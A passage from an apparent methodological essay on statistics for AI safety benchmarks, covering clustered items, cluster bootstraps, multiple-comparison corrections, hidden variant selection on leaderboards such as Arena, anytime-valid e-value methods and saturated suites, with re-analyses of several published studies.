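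Asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly creates clusters as well. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item of one benchmark ten times. The ratings had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More ratings would hardly help, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between ratings.

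### Which correlation matters for a comparison

When every model answers the same items, the relevant ρ is the correlation of the *differences* between two models, not of either model's scores. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. For an overall rate, the design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much precision as 407 independent ones. But because all four models answered every prompt, differences in difficulty between prompts largely canceled out when models were compared. Applying the same design effect to those comparisons would have made their confidence intervals too wide.

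*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about industrial maintenance, may have made that mistake. It has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and a model's scores within a rule had correlations of 0.87 to 0.91. The design effect was about 40, which widened a typical interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. The paper concludes that three leading models less than a point apart cannot be separated. But if the same rules were hard for all three, the interval for the paired difference between two of them could be much narrower. The conclusion may still be right, but checking it requires the within-rule correlation of the differences between the models' scores.

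*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated design effects for nine pairs of neighboring models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. It treated the 14 subjects as clusters of about 859 questions each. The median design effect was only 1.88, but two pairs had design effects of 6.7 and 31.5. In both of those pairs, a few subjects accounted for most of the gap between the models. Because the clusters were so large, a correlation below 0.04 was enough to produce the design effect of 31.5. Fourteen clusters are too few to estimate any of these values precisely.

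Mixed models can miss this kind of clustering. Mandujano Reyes recommends a mixed model with a random effect for each cluster and each question. Both effects are the same for every AI model, so they cancel when two AI models are compared, and the analysis treats the remaining errors as independent. In an example with six AI models and 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, the standard error of a gap between two AI models was 0.0130 with these random effects and 0.0128 with an ordinary paired test. Neither figure accounts for one AI model doing unusually badly on a whole cluster of questions. An evaluator can account for this by adding a random effect for each combination of AI model and cluster, or by resampling whole clusters.

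### Resampling whole clusters

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built a multilingual safety suite from 200 HarmBench requests. They translated each request into as many as 59 other languages, reworded it, and filled in different harmful details. All versions of a request share its content, so their bootstrap resampled whole requests, each with all its translations and variants.

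Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct had an ASR of 13.7% on translated prompts, with an interval from 12.2% to 15.2%. Treating the prompts as independent would have given a narrower interval, from 13.1% to 14.3%, even with only one prompt per request and language (about 12,000 in all). Adding languages and wordings makes the estimate more precise, but much less than adding the same number of independent prompts would.

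Neuwinger and colleagues did not follow the same principle in every test. To test whether local details in prompts, such as a real regional organization, changed the ASR, they treated 58 languages as independent units, although all 58 used versions of the same 200 requests. They applied Holm's correction across models. For Apertus-8B, local details raised the ASR from 10.1% to 12.2% (p < 0.001).

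The intervals based on whole requests imply standard errors of roughly 0.9 points for the translated prompts and 2.1 for the localized ones. The standard error of a difference cannot be smaller than the gap between the two standard errors, which is 1.2 points. The 2.1-point increase for Apertus-8B therefore has a z of at most about 1.8, and a p-value of at least 0.07 before correction. The drop from 13.0% to 6.0% for Apertus-70B has a z of at least 3.2 whatever the correlation, and it remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for the seven models. The Apertus-8B result may hold for other languages with these 200 requests, but the evidence that it extends to new requests is weak.

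Similar designs appear outside safety research. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) applies one sample of source conversations to all ten language versions and all test conditions in each bootstrap round. The same samples could therefore be used to compute a max-t threshold.

The right clusters are sometimes unclear. *SameFact* (2026), which tests whether models respond consistently to the same safety facts in different settings, first resampled matched pairs of items. It then repeated the analysis with the 43 template families behind those pairs, and again leaving out each family in turn. The main ordering held each time. This is a good check because items from one template may share quirks even when their subjects differ.

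Broader clusters are a safer choice for resampling, but there are fewer of them, and a bootstrap needs a reasonable number. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), resampling clusters made some intervals about 1.5 times wider. Those comparisons had only five clusters, so even the wider intervals are probably too narrow. With five clusters, the usual 95% threshold is 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96.

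### Errors in the extreme tail

A method that works well at the 5% level may fail at the much smaller levels that corrections use. Suppose an evaluator has 20 clusters and uses the normal distribution instead of the correct t-distribution with 19 degrees of freedom. At the 5% level, the true error rate is 6.5%, which is only slightly too high. At the Bonferroni level for 450 comparisons, it is about 0.10% instead of 0.011%, or nine times too high. The upper limit on the family-wise error rate then rises from 5% to about 46%.

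Goyal and Ray (2026) found a milder version of this problem in *Mind the Cap*, which studies how limits on response length affect the gap between solving mathematics questions in German, Thai or Swahili and translating them into English first. For their six main tests, they resampled 250 questions as clusters, keeping each question's languages, methods and repeated answers together. The strictest Holm threshold was 0.05/6 = 0.00833, and calibration runs produced slightly too many false positives at that level.

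Goyal and Ray had therefore planned to multiply every p-value by 1.3 before applying Holm. With this adjustment, the error rate at the strictest threshold was 0.00917, with a simulation error of 0.0012. That is consistent with the target but does not prove that the adjustment was large enough. Their study is a useful example because they checked the part of the distribution that their correction relied on. The factor of 1.3 applies only to that design, so another suite would need its own calibration.

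This check becomes difficult with 450 comparisons because the threshold, 0.00011, is about 75 times smaller. Estimating an error rate that low to within a tenth of its value would take around 900,000 simulated studies. Ordinary bootstrap p-values are also limited by the number of resamples. With 2,000, the smallest p-value above zero is about 0.0005, so no comparison can properly pass the threshold, however large the gap.

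### What readers need to check the dependence

A table of attack success rates with marginal intervals doesn't show whether two metrics share responses or whether 2,000 prompts come from 200 requests. To check, readers need one row for each response, with identifiers for the item, original request, template, language, model and repeated run. Each row should also give every judge's verdict and mark failed or missing responses. Readers can then calculate the correlation of paired differences within clusters, resample at the level they consider right, and apply the correction that suits their question.

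Evaluators can usually release such a file without publishing dangerous material, because anonymous identifiers are enough to show which items belong together. Mandujano Reyes released the item-level data behind the six-model example, and Goyal and Ray say they intend to release the score for every response.

If a developer will not release individual results, the next best thing is to release the covariance matrix of all the scores, calculated by resampling whole clusters. For ten models and ten metrics, the matrix contains 5,050 distinct numbers. If there are enough clusters for the scores to be roughly normally distributed, readers could use the matrix to calculate the standard error of any gap between scores and a max-t threshold for any set of comparisons. They would still have to trust the developer's choice of clusters.

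## Which comparisons belong in the family

Readers who have all the item-level results can correct for any set of comparisons, but they still have to decide which comparisons to include. The family could be the one claim a developer makes, every comparison in a table, every comparison in a report, or every comparison the developer ran, including unpublished ones.

Suppose a developer compares its new model with nine rivals on 10 metrics and finds it safer than one of them, with p = 0.0005. Before release, the developer had tested 20 *checkpoints* (versions of a model saved from different stages or variants of its training) and published results for only one.

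| Family | Comparisons | Bonferroni threshold | Gap needed, in standard errors | Does p = 0.0005 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim, fixed in advance | 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 | yes |
| One table: ten models, one metric | 45 | 0.0011 | 3.26 | yes |
| The whole report | 450 | 0.00011 | 3.87 | no |
| Everything run | 2,160 | 0.000023 | 4.23 | no |

The last row counts 180 pairs between the 20 checkpoints and the nine rivals, plus 36 pairs among the rivals, on 10 metrics each. Even with this many comparisons, the required gap is only slightly more than double what a single claim needs. The choice of family therefore changes whether a gap passes only when the gap is between about 2 and 4.2 standard errors.

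If the developer would have reported this comparison whatever the result, defenders of the smallest family are right that running other tests doesn't change the evidence about this pair. But if the developer picked it from a table because it looked good, the other entries matter, because chance could have made any of them look good instead. A sensible rule is to include every comparison that the developer could have reported instead of this one. This rule excludes tests run to debug the scoring code but includes comparisons with a checkpoint that the developer dropped because of its score.

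One objection is that this rule puts thorough developers at a disadvantage, since a developer who runs ten suites faces a stricter threshold than one who runs only one. The developer can avoid most of this disadvantage by naming one main comparison beforehand and labeling the rest exploratory. A harder problem is that the rule depends on what the developer would have done with other results, which outsiders usually don't know.

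### How selection inflates a score

If ten checkpoints are equally safe and their scores have independent errors, the best score will be, on average, about 1.5 standard errors better than its true value. With a true ASR of 10% and 500 items, one standard error is 1.3 points, so the developer should expect to report about 7.9%. In an ordinary two-sided test, this checkpoint would then appear significantly safer than an equally safe rival about 14% of the time, instead of 2.5%.

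Checkpoints tested on the same items usually make many of the same errors, which reduces the inflation. If their scores have correlation ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75 it is half as large, so the expected reported figure is about 9.0%.

The developer should still release the checkpoint that scores best. If the true ASRs vary as much as the random errors do, that checkpoint will look about 2.2 standard errors better than the average one, and half of that advantage will be real. However, the developer should not report the score used to select it as an unbiased estimate.

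The same applies to system prompts if the developer releases the model with the prompt it tested. Choosing a judge, suite or metric after seeing the results is worse, because it changes the measurement without changing the model. A judge that systematically misses one model's harmful responses will keep doing so on new items. A developer with 5 checkpoints, 2 system prompts, 3 judges, 4 suites and 2 metrics has 240 results to choose from and may report only one.

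### Private variants on Arena

The best evidence of hidden selection comes from Arena, the leaderboard based on people's votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. They found that Meta had tested as many as 27 private variants in one month before releasing Llama 4. Arena let some providers test many variants at once and did not require them to publish every score. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

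The leaderboard had also dropped 205 of the 243 models without notice, while its official list of retired models included only 47. Later readers therefore could not reconstruct the family of comparisons, even among models that had once been public.

Arena's operators rejected the findings. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, published under the platform's earlier name, LMArena, says that any provider could submit as many private variants as capacity allowed. It also points out that when one checkpoint was submitted twice and scored 1069 and 1054, the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference is within ordinary noise.

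That is correct, but picking the highest of several noisy scores favors variants that got lucky. Those intervals imply standard errors of about 12 points. Each variant on Arena gets its own votes, so the errors should be close to independent, and the best of 27 identical submissions would be expected to score about 24 points above its true rating by luck alone.

According to The Decoder, the operators also defended testing variants before release, calling it "a positive thing" if it helps developers find the one that users prefer. That is a reason to choose a variant this way, but it doesn't make the winning variant's score unbiased.

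Arena has since tightened its rules in one respect. Under a policy updated on April 30, 2026, a provider must make a model public within two weeks of its score's release and confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes models that break these rules until it can re-evaluate them. This prevents a provider from advertising one model's score and releasing another, but the provider can still test 27 variants and release the one with the luckiest score. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by permanently publishing every submitted variant's score and setting a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time per provider.

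Arena measures preference, so these findings don't show how often developers select which safety results to report. Developers have at least as much opportunity to be selective with safety results as with Arena scores, since they run many safety tests on their own computers.

### How many hidden variants can a lead survive?

An outsider who doesn't know the number of variants can ask how many it would take to undermine a claim. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, a study from September, calculated this for the Open LLM Leaderboard. Their null hypothesis is that none of a provider's k variants is truly better than a fixed rival. The chance of a misleading lead is greatest when all the variants are exactly as good as the rival. In that case, the probability that the best one leads by more than m is

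P(lead > m) = E[1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ_w))^k].

The lead m is measured in standard errors of a single score, Φ is the normal distribution function, and ρ_w is the correlation between the variants' scores. G is the chance error that all k comparisons share, partly because they use the same rival. It has mean 0 and variance 1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b, where ρ_b is the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's. For a given G, the k-th power is the probability that every variant's lead stays below m, and the expectation averages this probability over G.

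Yang and Chen apply this to the model in first place on the leaderboard's first version, which led its comparator by 2.61 standard errors of the difference. With no hidden variants, the lead is significant. It remains significant with up to 11 variants under a Bonferroni correction, and with up to 13 or 17 under the formula, depending on which of two illustrative assumptions is made about their correlation. With 27 variants, the number that Singh and colleagues found on Arena, the lead is significant only if every two variants have a correlation of at least 0.69. That minimum rises to 0.85 once the calculation allows for selection's effect on the estimated standard error and on the estimated correlation with the comparator. Every family of public models they measured on this leaderboard's combined score had at least one pair with a correlation of 0.79 or less, so the lead would remain significant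 with 27 variants only if the hidden ones were unusually alike.

Of 394 claims that one model was better than the one ranked just below it, 391 lacked statistical support even before accounting for hidden variants. The median lead was only 0.17 standard errors. Accounting for hidden variants therefore changes the conclusion for very few claims on this leaderboard, though these include the claim about first place, which readers are most likely to notice.

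The correlation is also hard to estimate. In one family of fine-tuned models, it was 0.90 across all questions pooled but 0.46 for the score that determined rank. That score weighted two tests equally, and the smaller one, with 1,319 questions, caused 91% of its random variation. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects of the larger test instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92. A safety score that weights a small jailbreak suite and a large one equally would have the same problem.

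These calculations assume that the provider fixed its variants before seeing any scores, so their guarantee does not cover a developer who uses each result to design the next variant. Designing variants this way can improve test scores a lot. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test drawn from Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This improvement would persist on new items from the same source, so correcting for the number of variants would not remove it.

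### Correcting the winner's score

Selection also inflates the top score when every model is public. Xu and colleagues estimated this inflation with the bootstrap they used for rank ranges:

1. Draw m tasks at random with replacement, where m is smaller than the benchmark's N tasks. They used about N^0.9, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500.
2. Rank the models on the drawn tasks and find the winner.
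3. Subtract the winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, average the results and multiply by √(m/N), since luck has less influence on the full benchmark.
5. Subtract the result from the published top score.

Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest correction lowered the top score from 86.8% to 82.9% on an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks. To check the method, Xu and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark in half, chose the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulations with known true scores, it removed most of the average inflation, which fell from 1.41 points to 0.21, but it reduced the typical error in an individual winner's score only from 1.97 points to 1.55.

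Unlike shrinkage, this method doesn't assume a distribution for the true scores, but it needs every competitor's results, so it can correct for 173 public entries but not for 26 private checkpoints. Xu and colleagues list selective reporting among the biases the method doesn't correct.

### New results and repeated looks

A leaderboard's family of comparisons also grows over time. Adding an eleventh model creates ten new pairs, and adding test items changes the results for existing pairs. Each recalculation with new data creates another chance of a false positive, though rereading an unchanged table does not. If two models are equally safe and the evaluator tests the difference at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of items, using all the data so far, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%.

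With *e-values*, an evaluator can check the results as often as they like. An e-value is any nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. For example, suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets that model A is safer than model B, staking a quarter of their money on each item. The money grows by 25% if only B complies with the harmful request, shrinks by 25% if only A complies, and otherwise stays the same. If A is no safer than B, these bets are fair or unfavorable, so the gambler's expected money never exceeds $1, and the amount they hold is an e-value.

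By *Ville's inequality*, such a gambler has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching $20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at $20 would expect to finish with more than 0.05 × $20 = $1, which is impossible with fair bets. An evaluator can therefore check after every item and declare A safer as soon as the money reaches $20. With no losses, that takes 14 items on which only B complies. For the 30 directional comparisons among six models, Bonferroni raises the target to $600, which takes 29 such items.

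Khosravi and Huo start a set of bets for each directional claim, averaging over five stake sizes because the best one depends on the unknown gap between the models. For every possible order of the models, including ties, they average the gamblers' money over all the claims that would be false if that order were true. They permanently reject an order when its average reaches $20, and report only the claims that hold in every remaining order. Three models have 13 possible orders and eight have 545,835, so larger leaderboards need a shortcut or an optimization program.

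In a simulation with 200 looks at the data, this method produced false statements in 1.6% of runs, compared with 30% to 51% for Holm's procedure. It can also save computing time, because the evaluator can stop testing a model once its position is clear enough. Determining which of 395 models belonged in the top three on MMLU took 6.2% of the full evaluation.

The new method has somewhat less power than a single planned Holm analysis. In one simulation of six models, Holm established an average of 12.98 of the 13 true differences and the new method 12.79. In another with near ties, the figures were 11.97 and 11.62 of 15. Since each established difference shortens two models' rank ranges by one place, these losses widen the average range by only 0.06 to 0.12 places. The loss can be larger on small samples. After a quarter of TruthfulQA, or about 200 questions, Holm had established 35% of the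 true differences among the 395 models and the new method only 19%. Many safety suites have no more than about 200 items. By the halfway point of TruthfulQA, the new method was slightly ahead, partly because it takes into account that the benchmark is finite.

In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, also from September, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a different kind of repetition, running the same benchmark several times because a model's answers vary between runs. On GSM8K, a mathematics test, 9 of 20 single runs ranked ten models differently from the average of all 20. After each run, they bet on the difference between each pair of models, keeping related items, such as the turns of one conversation, together.

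A version of Holm's procedure for e-values combines the bets. The target for each comparison's gambler is $20 plus the total shortfall of all other gamblers still below $20. If 29 of 30 gamblers still have $1 each, the target for the last one is 20 + 29 × 19 = $571. This target falls as the other gamblers approach $20.

On GSM8K the method settled 41 of 45 pairs after two runs. In a simulation with ten models and independent items, it needed an average of 23.8 runs to identify the top four, compared with 9.8 for ordinary Holm with t-tests. But Holm, checked after every run, made at least one false claim in 25% of simulations, while the new method made none. In another simulation, the new method's rank ranges averaged 1.6 places wide, compared with 4.4 for a Holm-based method. That version of Holm used unusually cautious bounds, so this result doesn't show that repeated checking can be allowed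 without widening the ranges.

Gao and colleagues' method also allows the leaderboard to change. When new items arrive, every gambler starts again with $1, and the evaluator divides the 5% error rate among the versions of the benchmark. For new models, the evaluator sets aside part of the error rate in advance and tests only the pairs that include a newcomer. The decision to add a model must not depend on the results so far. Khosravi and Huo's method requires a fixed list of models. Both methods' guarantees apply to a fixed benchmark, but Khosravi and Huo's also covers new items if the tested items are a random sample.

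### When an outsider cannot count the comparisons

None of these methods can correct for undisclosed results. Khosravi and Huo state that their guarantee covers the decision to stop an evaluation but not the choice of which variants to publish. An outsider who sees one p-value cannot tell whether the developer made one comparison or 2,160.

Registering a plan helps if the plan names the checkpoint, system prompt, suite, judge, metric and wording of the claim, and if there is evidence that nobody had seen the results before it was registered.

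Held-out items are a stronger solution. If the developer chooses among 27 checkpoints on one set of items and tests only the winner on another, the second score has no selection bias, and the 27 checkpoints no longer belong in the family, even if their number is unknown. Splitting a suite in half increases the standard error by about 40%, so new items are better if the evaluator can write them. The developer can use the held-out set for only one choice. If the developer responds to a disappointing result by testing another checkpoint on the same held-out items, selection can bias those scores too.

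An independent evaluator can keep those items secret, choose the judge and metric, and refuse second attempts. The evaluator must also be free to publish any result, or the developer could commission several evaluations and release only the best. Independence alone isn't enough, since Arena was independent of Meta and still accepted 27 variants.

### A record that could settle the dispute

Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask providers for the number of candidates and a record of how they fixed the list before seeing any scores. They warn that a declared number alone doesn't prove that the provider followed this procedure. A useful record would contain:

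- an entry for every run, made before anyone saw its results, including runs that failed or that someone stopped early
- a digital fingerprint of the checkpoint and system prompt, with the versions of the suite and judge
- every metric calculated, and each candidate's result on every item
- the time when the people making decisions first saw each result, and what they then kept, changed or dropped
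- the time when they fixed the claim, the comparisons and the rule for stopping.

An evaluator with item-level results for every candidate could use a max-t correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni when the checkpoints are similar. A developer could still leave runs out of its own record, so an outside evaluator should keep the record and run the deciding test.

Such a record would settle the dispute over p = 0.0005. If the developer had chosen only the checkpoint, from 20 candidates, using the same items, the family would have 20 comparisons and the threshold would be 0.0025, so the claim would pass. If the developer had also chosen among five suites and two metrics, the family would have 200 comparisons and the threshold would be 0.00025, so the claim would fail. If the developer had made all those choices on other items, the family would have one comparison and the claim would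 pass at 0.05.

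## Whether real safety suites can separate models after correction

Even with a full record of every comparison, a correction is of little use if no gap between models on a real safety suite is large enough to remain significant after it. Critics say this is the usual outcome, leaving no differences to report. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025), a study from the evaluation company Aymara, seems to support them.

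Contreras gave 20 commercial models 250 adversarial prompts, 25 for each of ten policies on subjects such as misinformation, self-harm and privacy, then dropped 24 prompts that Aymara's AI judge had scored inconsistently, leaving 226. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest average safety score, 86.2%, and Cohere's Command R had the lowest, 52.4%. None of the 190 pairs of models differed significantly under Tukey's method, including these two, which were 34 points apart.

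Even with 4,520 judged responses, the study could not show that 86% is better than 52%, mainly because of how it measured noise. The correction played a smaller part, so the result supports the critics less than it first appears to.

### A re-analysis of the Aymara study

Contreras used a one-way analysis of variance, which compares how much the models' averages differ with how much the ten domain scores vary within each model. The ratio of the two, called F, was 1.68 (p = 0.04). Tukey's method then used the variation within models to measure chance error.

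Most of that variation comes from differences in difficulty between domains, not from chance. The 20 models averaged 95.7% on misinformation but only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, where even Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 45.5%. All the models were tested on the same ten domains, so a hard domain lowers every model's score and cannot explain why one model beats another. The one-way test nevertheless treated the differences between domains as noise. A two-way analysis removes them, just as a paired comparison removes differences between items.

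The published figures are enough to run the two-way analysis. The results below were calculated from those figures and do not appear in Contreras's paper.

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 20,300 | 19 | 1,069 |
| Domains | 86,000 | 9 | 9,560 |
| Remainder | 28,300 | 171 | 166 |

The first row comes from the 20 average scores. The models' standard deviations give the total of the other two rows, about 114,400, and the F from Contreras's separate test for differences between domains (37.37) determines how that total is split. The one-way test divides 1,069 by 635 (114,400/180), which reproduces the published F of 1.68. Dividing 1,069 by 166 instead gives an F of about 6.4, with a p-value far below 0.001.

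The smaller error also reduces the gap needed to separate two models. With 20 models, Tukey's method requires a gap of about 3.6 times its standard error. Each model's average covers ten domains, so the standard error of a gap in the original analysis is √(2 × 635/10) = 11.3 points, and the required gap is about 41 points. No two models are that far apart. In the two-way analysis, the standard error is √(2 × 166/10) = 5.8 points, and the required gap is about 21 points.

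With the same correction, roughly 30 of the 190 pairs differ significantly. Command R scores significantly below each of the top ten models. Every significant pair has one model from the top half of the table and one from the bottom half. The top ten average between 75.5% and 86.2%, and none differs significantly from another.

This calculation treats the ten domains as a sample from a larger population of safety policies, so it concerns how the models would compare on other policies of the same kind. Contreras does not present the ten as exhaustive, but chose them from research, providers' usage policies and regulations, so they are not a random sample.

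It also assumes that the remaining variation is equally large everywhere, which is doubtful because many scores are close to the maximum. Twelve models scored 100% on misinformation, where the standard deviation between models was 6.7 points, compared with 24.9 for sexually explicit content. A single standard error will be too large for some pairs and too small for others. Seven of the passing pairs pass by less than a point, so a more careful analysis could reverse those results.

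A buyer who cares only about these ten policies can use all 226 responses the judge scored from each model, rather than the ten domain scores used in both analyses above. If we keep the domains fixed and treat the prompts within them as independent, the required gap falls to between 10 and 14 points for most pairs, and roughly 80 to 90 pairs pass. Still, no two of the top nine models differ significantly. The number of pairs that pass could be lower if some prompts for a policy are near copies of each other, or higher if the analysis compares the models prompt by prompt.

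Contreras attributes the lack of significant pairs to the small sample of ten evaluations per model and expects a larger set to reveal differences. Contreras is probably right, but the existing data already support about 30 differences between models.

### How many items correction costs

An evaluator can work out the cost of a correction before running a suite. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap d, the number of items needed is approximately

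n = (c + 0.84)² × v / d²,

where c is the threshold in standard errors and v is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on one item. The 0.84 provides the 80% power. For two models tested on separate items, v = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B), where p_A and p_B are their true ASRs.

For ASRs of 10% and 15%, v is 0.2175. A single comparison has a threshold of 1.96 and needs about 680 items per model. Under Bonferroni for 450 comparisons, the threshold is 3.87 and each model needs about 1,900 items, or 2.8 times as many. Narrowing the gap to 10% versus 12% increases the number of items needed more than this correction does. Distinguishing those two rates takes about 3,800 items per model without correction and about 10,800 with it.

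Pairing lowers v, and therefore the number of items needed, when the models' results on the same items are positively correlated. The table gives the number of items for ASRs of 10% and 15%.

| Correlation between the models' results | One comparison | 45 comparisons | 450 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (or separate items) | 680 | 1,460 | 1,900 |
| 0.5 | 350 | 740 | 980 |
| 0.79 | 150 | 320 | 420 |

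The last row shows the highest correlation possible with these ASRs, which occurs when the less safe model complies with every request that the safer one does, plus some others. At a correlation of about two thirds, pairing offsets the extra items that a Bonferroni correction for 450 comparisons requires.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) shows how much pairing can matter. Young tested ten moderation models on the same 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 85.3% correctly and WildGuard-7B 82.8%. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of prompts, the 2.5-point gap would have a z of about 1.8, which isn't significant even without a correction. Young used McNemar's test, which compares only the prompts that one model got right and the other got wrong. The result was p < 0.001, below the Bonferroni threshold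 of 0.0011 for 45 pairs.

A p-value that small is possible only if Qwen3Guard and WildGuard differed on at most about 120 prompts. They would then share around 170 mistakes, out of about 212 for Qwen3Guard and 249 for WildGuard.

The result applies to prompts like those in the test, and 1,300 of the 1,445 came from public datasets. Qwen3Guard was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the 145 new ones. Young suspects that some models had seen the public prompts in training. Qwen3Guard's lead is therefore statistically sound on this mixture of prompts, but it is weak evidence of which of the two models would do better against attacks that neither has seen.

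### Studies that are too small before any correction

Some suites would have trouble separating models even without correction. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) studies whether models flatter or agree with users more when they work as agents. It tested six models with 200 responses per condition each, which gave the single-model comparisons a power of only 0.42 to 0.80. Correcting for six comparisons would lower that to about 0.19 to 0.57, calculated from those figures. The paper makes no correction because its main claim is about all six models together. That claim rests on 1,200 responses per condition and has a z of 5.72, so it would survive a correction for 450 comparisons. The paper also notes that five of the six models moved in the same direction, but this adds little evidence, since six fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly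 22% of the time.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), seven models answered 250 prompts each, and 14 of the 21 pairs differed at p < 0.05. The paper applies no correction because it describes the evaluation as exploratory. If all seven models were equal, we would expect about one significant pair, so most of the 14 differences are probably real. For attack success rates near 50% and separate samples of 250, significance requires a gap of about 9 points without correction and about 14 points with a Bonferroni correction for 21 pairs. Correction would remove only the pairs with gaps between those two figures. At least two pairs would remain significant, because Mistral-7B differed from both Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B at p < 0.001, below the corrected threshold of 0.0024.

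With very few runs, only very large effects remain significant after correction. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tests defenses against attacks that plant instructions in an AI agent's long-term memory, using 40 runs for each condition. After Holm's correction for 108 comparisons, ten were significant. If an attack never succeeds in one condition, it must succeed in at least 11 of the 40 runs in the other for the difference to be significant, a gap of 27.5 percentage points. The correction hardly mattered here because every observed effect for a single model was either at most 2.5 points or at least 97.5.

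By the paper's own account, it could easily have missed effects between those extremes. Its power calculation gives only a 21% chance of detecting a difference between 0% and 10%, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 80 runs per condition. Telling 50% from 60% with the same 80% chance would take about 450 per condition.

### When both models refuse almost everything

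As models get safer, a suite can become *saturated*, meaning that the models being compared get the same result on nearly every item. In a paired test, items with identical results don't help show which of two models is safer, so a suite of 5,000 prompts can contain almost no useful evidence.

If two models are equally safe, each item on which they differ is equally likely to favor either one. When they differ on k items, the smallest possible two-sided p-value from the exact form of McNemar's test is therefore 2 × (1/2)^k, which occurs when all k items favor the same model.

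| Comparisons in the family | Bonferroni threshold | Fewest differing items that can pass, all favoring one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 45 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 450 | 0.00011 | 15 |

With 14 such items, the p-value is 0.00012, slightly above the strictest threshold. To meet that threshold, the evaluator needs 18 items favoring the leading model if one favors the other model, and 21 if two do. Chandrahas's software uses this exact test whenever two models differ on fewer than 25 items, because the usual approximation is unreliable for such small numbers.

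Suppose model A refuses every request in a suite. After correction for 450 comparisons, A is significantly safer than B only if B complies with at least 15 requests. That is an ASR of 3.75% on HarmBench's 400 requests, but 15% on a suite of 100. So an evaluator using 100 requests and this correction cannot show that a model with an ASR of 0% is safer than one with an ASR of 14%. If the evaluator had named that pair in advance, B would have needed to comply with only 6 requests.

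No statistical test can separate the results of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of the most capable models in *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026). Naphade tested 14 models on 2,680 prompts, two for each of 335 harm categories in each of four languages, with the categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. A refusal scored 1, a partial answer 0.5 and full compliance 0. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00, so they did not differ on any item, and the p-value is 1 with or without a correction.

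The providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model, so these perfect scores do not show how the models themselves would have responded. This may not matter to a developer who will use both models behind those filters, but the 2,680 prompts provide no evidence about which model is safer without a filter.

The scores are also compatible with a difference between the two filtered systems. If the prompts were independent, 2,680 refusals would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.11%. But the eight prompts in each category include translations of each other. If each set of eight counts as one independent observation, the limit rises to about 0.9%.

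The usual remedy for saturation is to write harder prompts. *AIR-BENCH Live* replaced the prompts of its 2024 predecessor, and the average English score across the 14 models fell by 0.06. DeepSeek V3.2 dropped from 0.69 to 0.49, but the top two models stayed at 1.00. New prompts can also change the ranking. Kimi K2 scored higher than Grok 4.3 on the old prompts (0.81 to 0.74) but lower on the new ones (0.62 to 0.72). Replacing a saturated suite may let an evaluator separate models, but the claim is then about resistance to a different set of prompts.

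The other 12 models are far from saturated, with scores from 0.17 to 0.89. Claude Haiku 4.5 leads the next model, Grok 4.3, by 0.17. A very cautious analysis would assume that each of the 335 categories provides only one independent observation, that scores vary as much as possible, and that pairing gives no benefit. Correcting for 450 comparisons would then require a gap of about 0.15, so Haiku's lead would be significant even under these assumptions. Grok's lead of 0.08 over Llama 3.3 70B would not be, but it would pass comfortably if all 2,680 prompts were independent, so judging it requires accounting for how the prompts cluster by category.

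### Harms too rare for a test suite

The most serious harms may be so rare that neither model fails once. Kaur calculates how much a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, should change someone's mind about whether a model's harm rate is 0.1% or half that. The *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the result is under the two rates, is

(0.999/0.9995)^520 = 0.77.

A ratio of 1 would be no evidence for either rate. A reader who initially thought the two rates equally likely would end up giving the higher one a probability of 44%.

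The same clean result is informative for more common harms. If the true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is about 0.07, and the reader's probability for the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. Kaur uses this contrast to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether.

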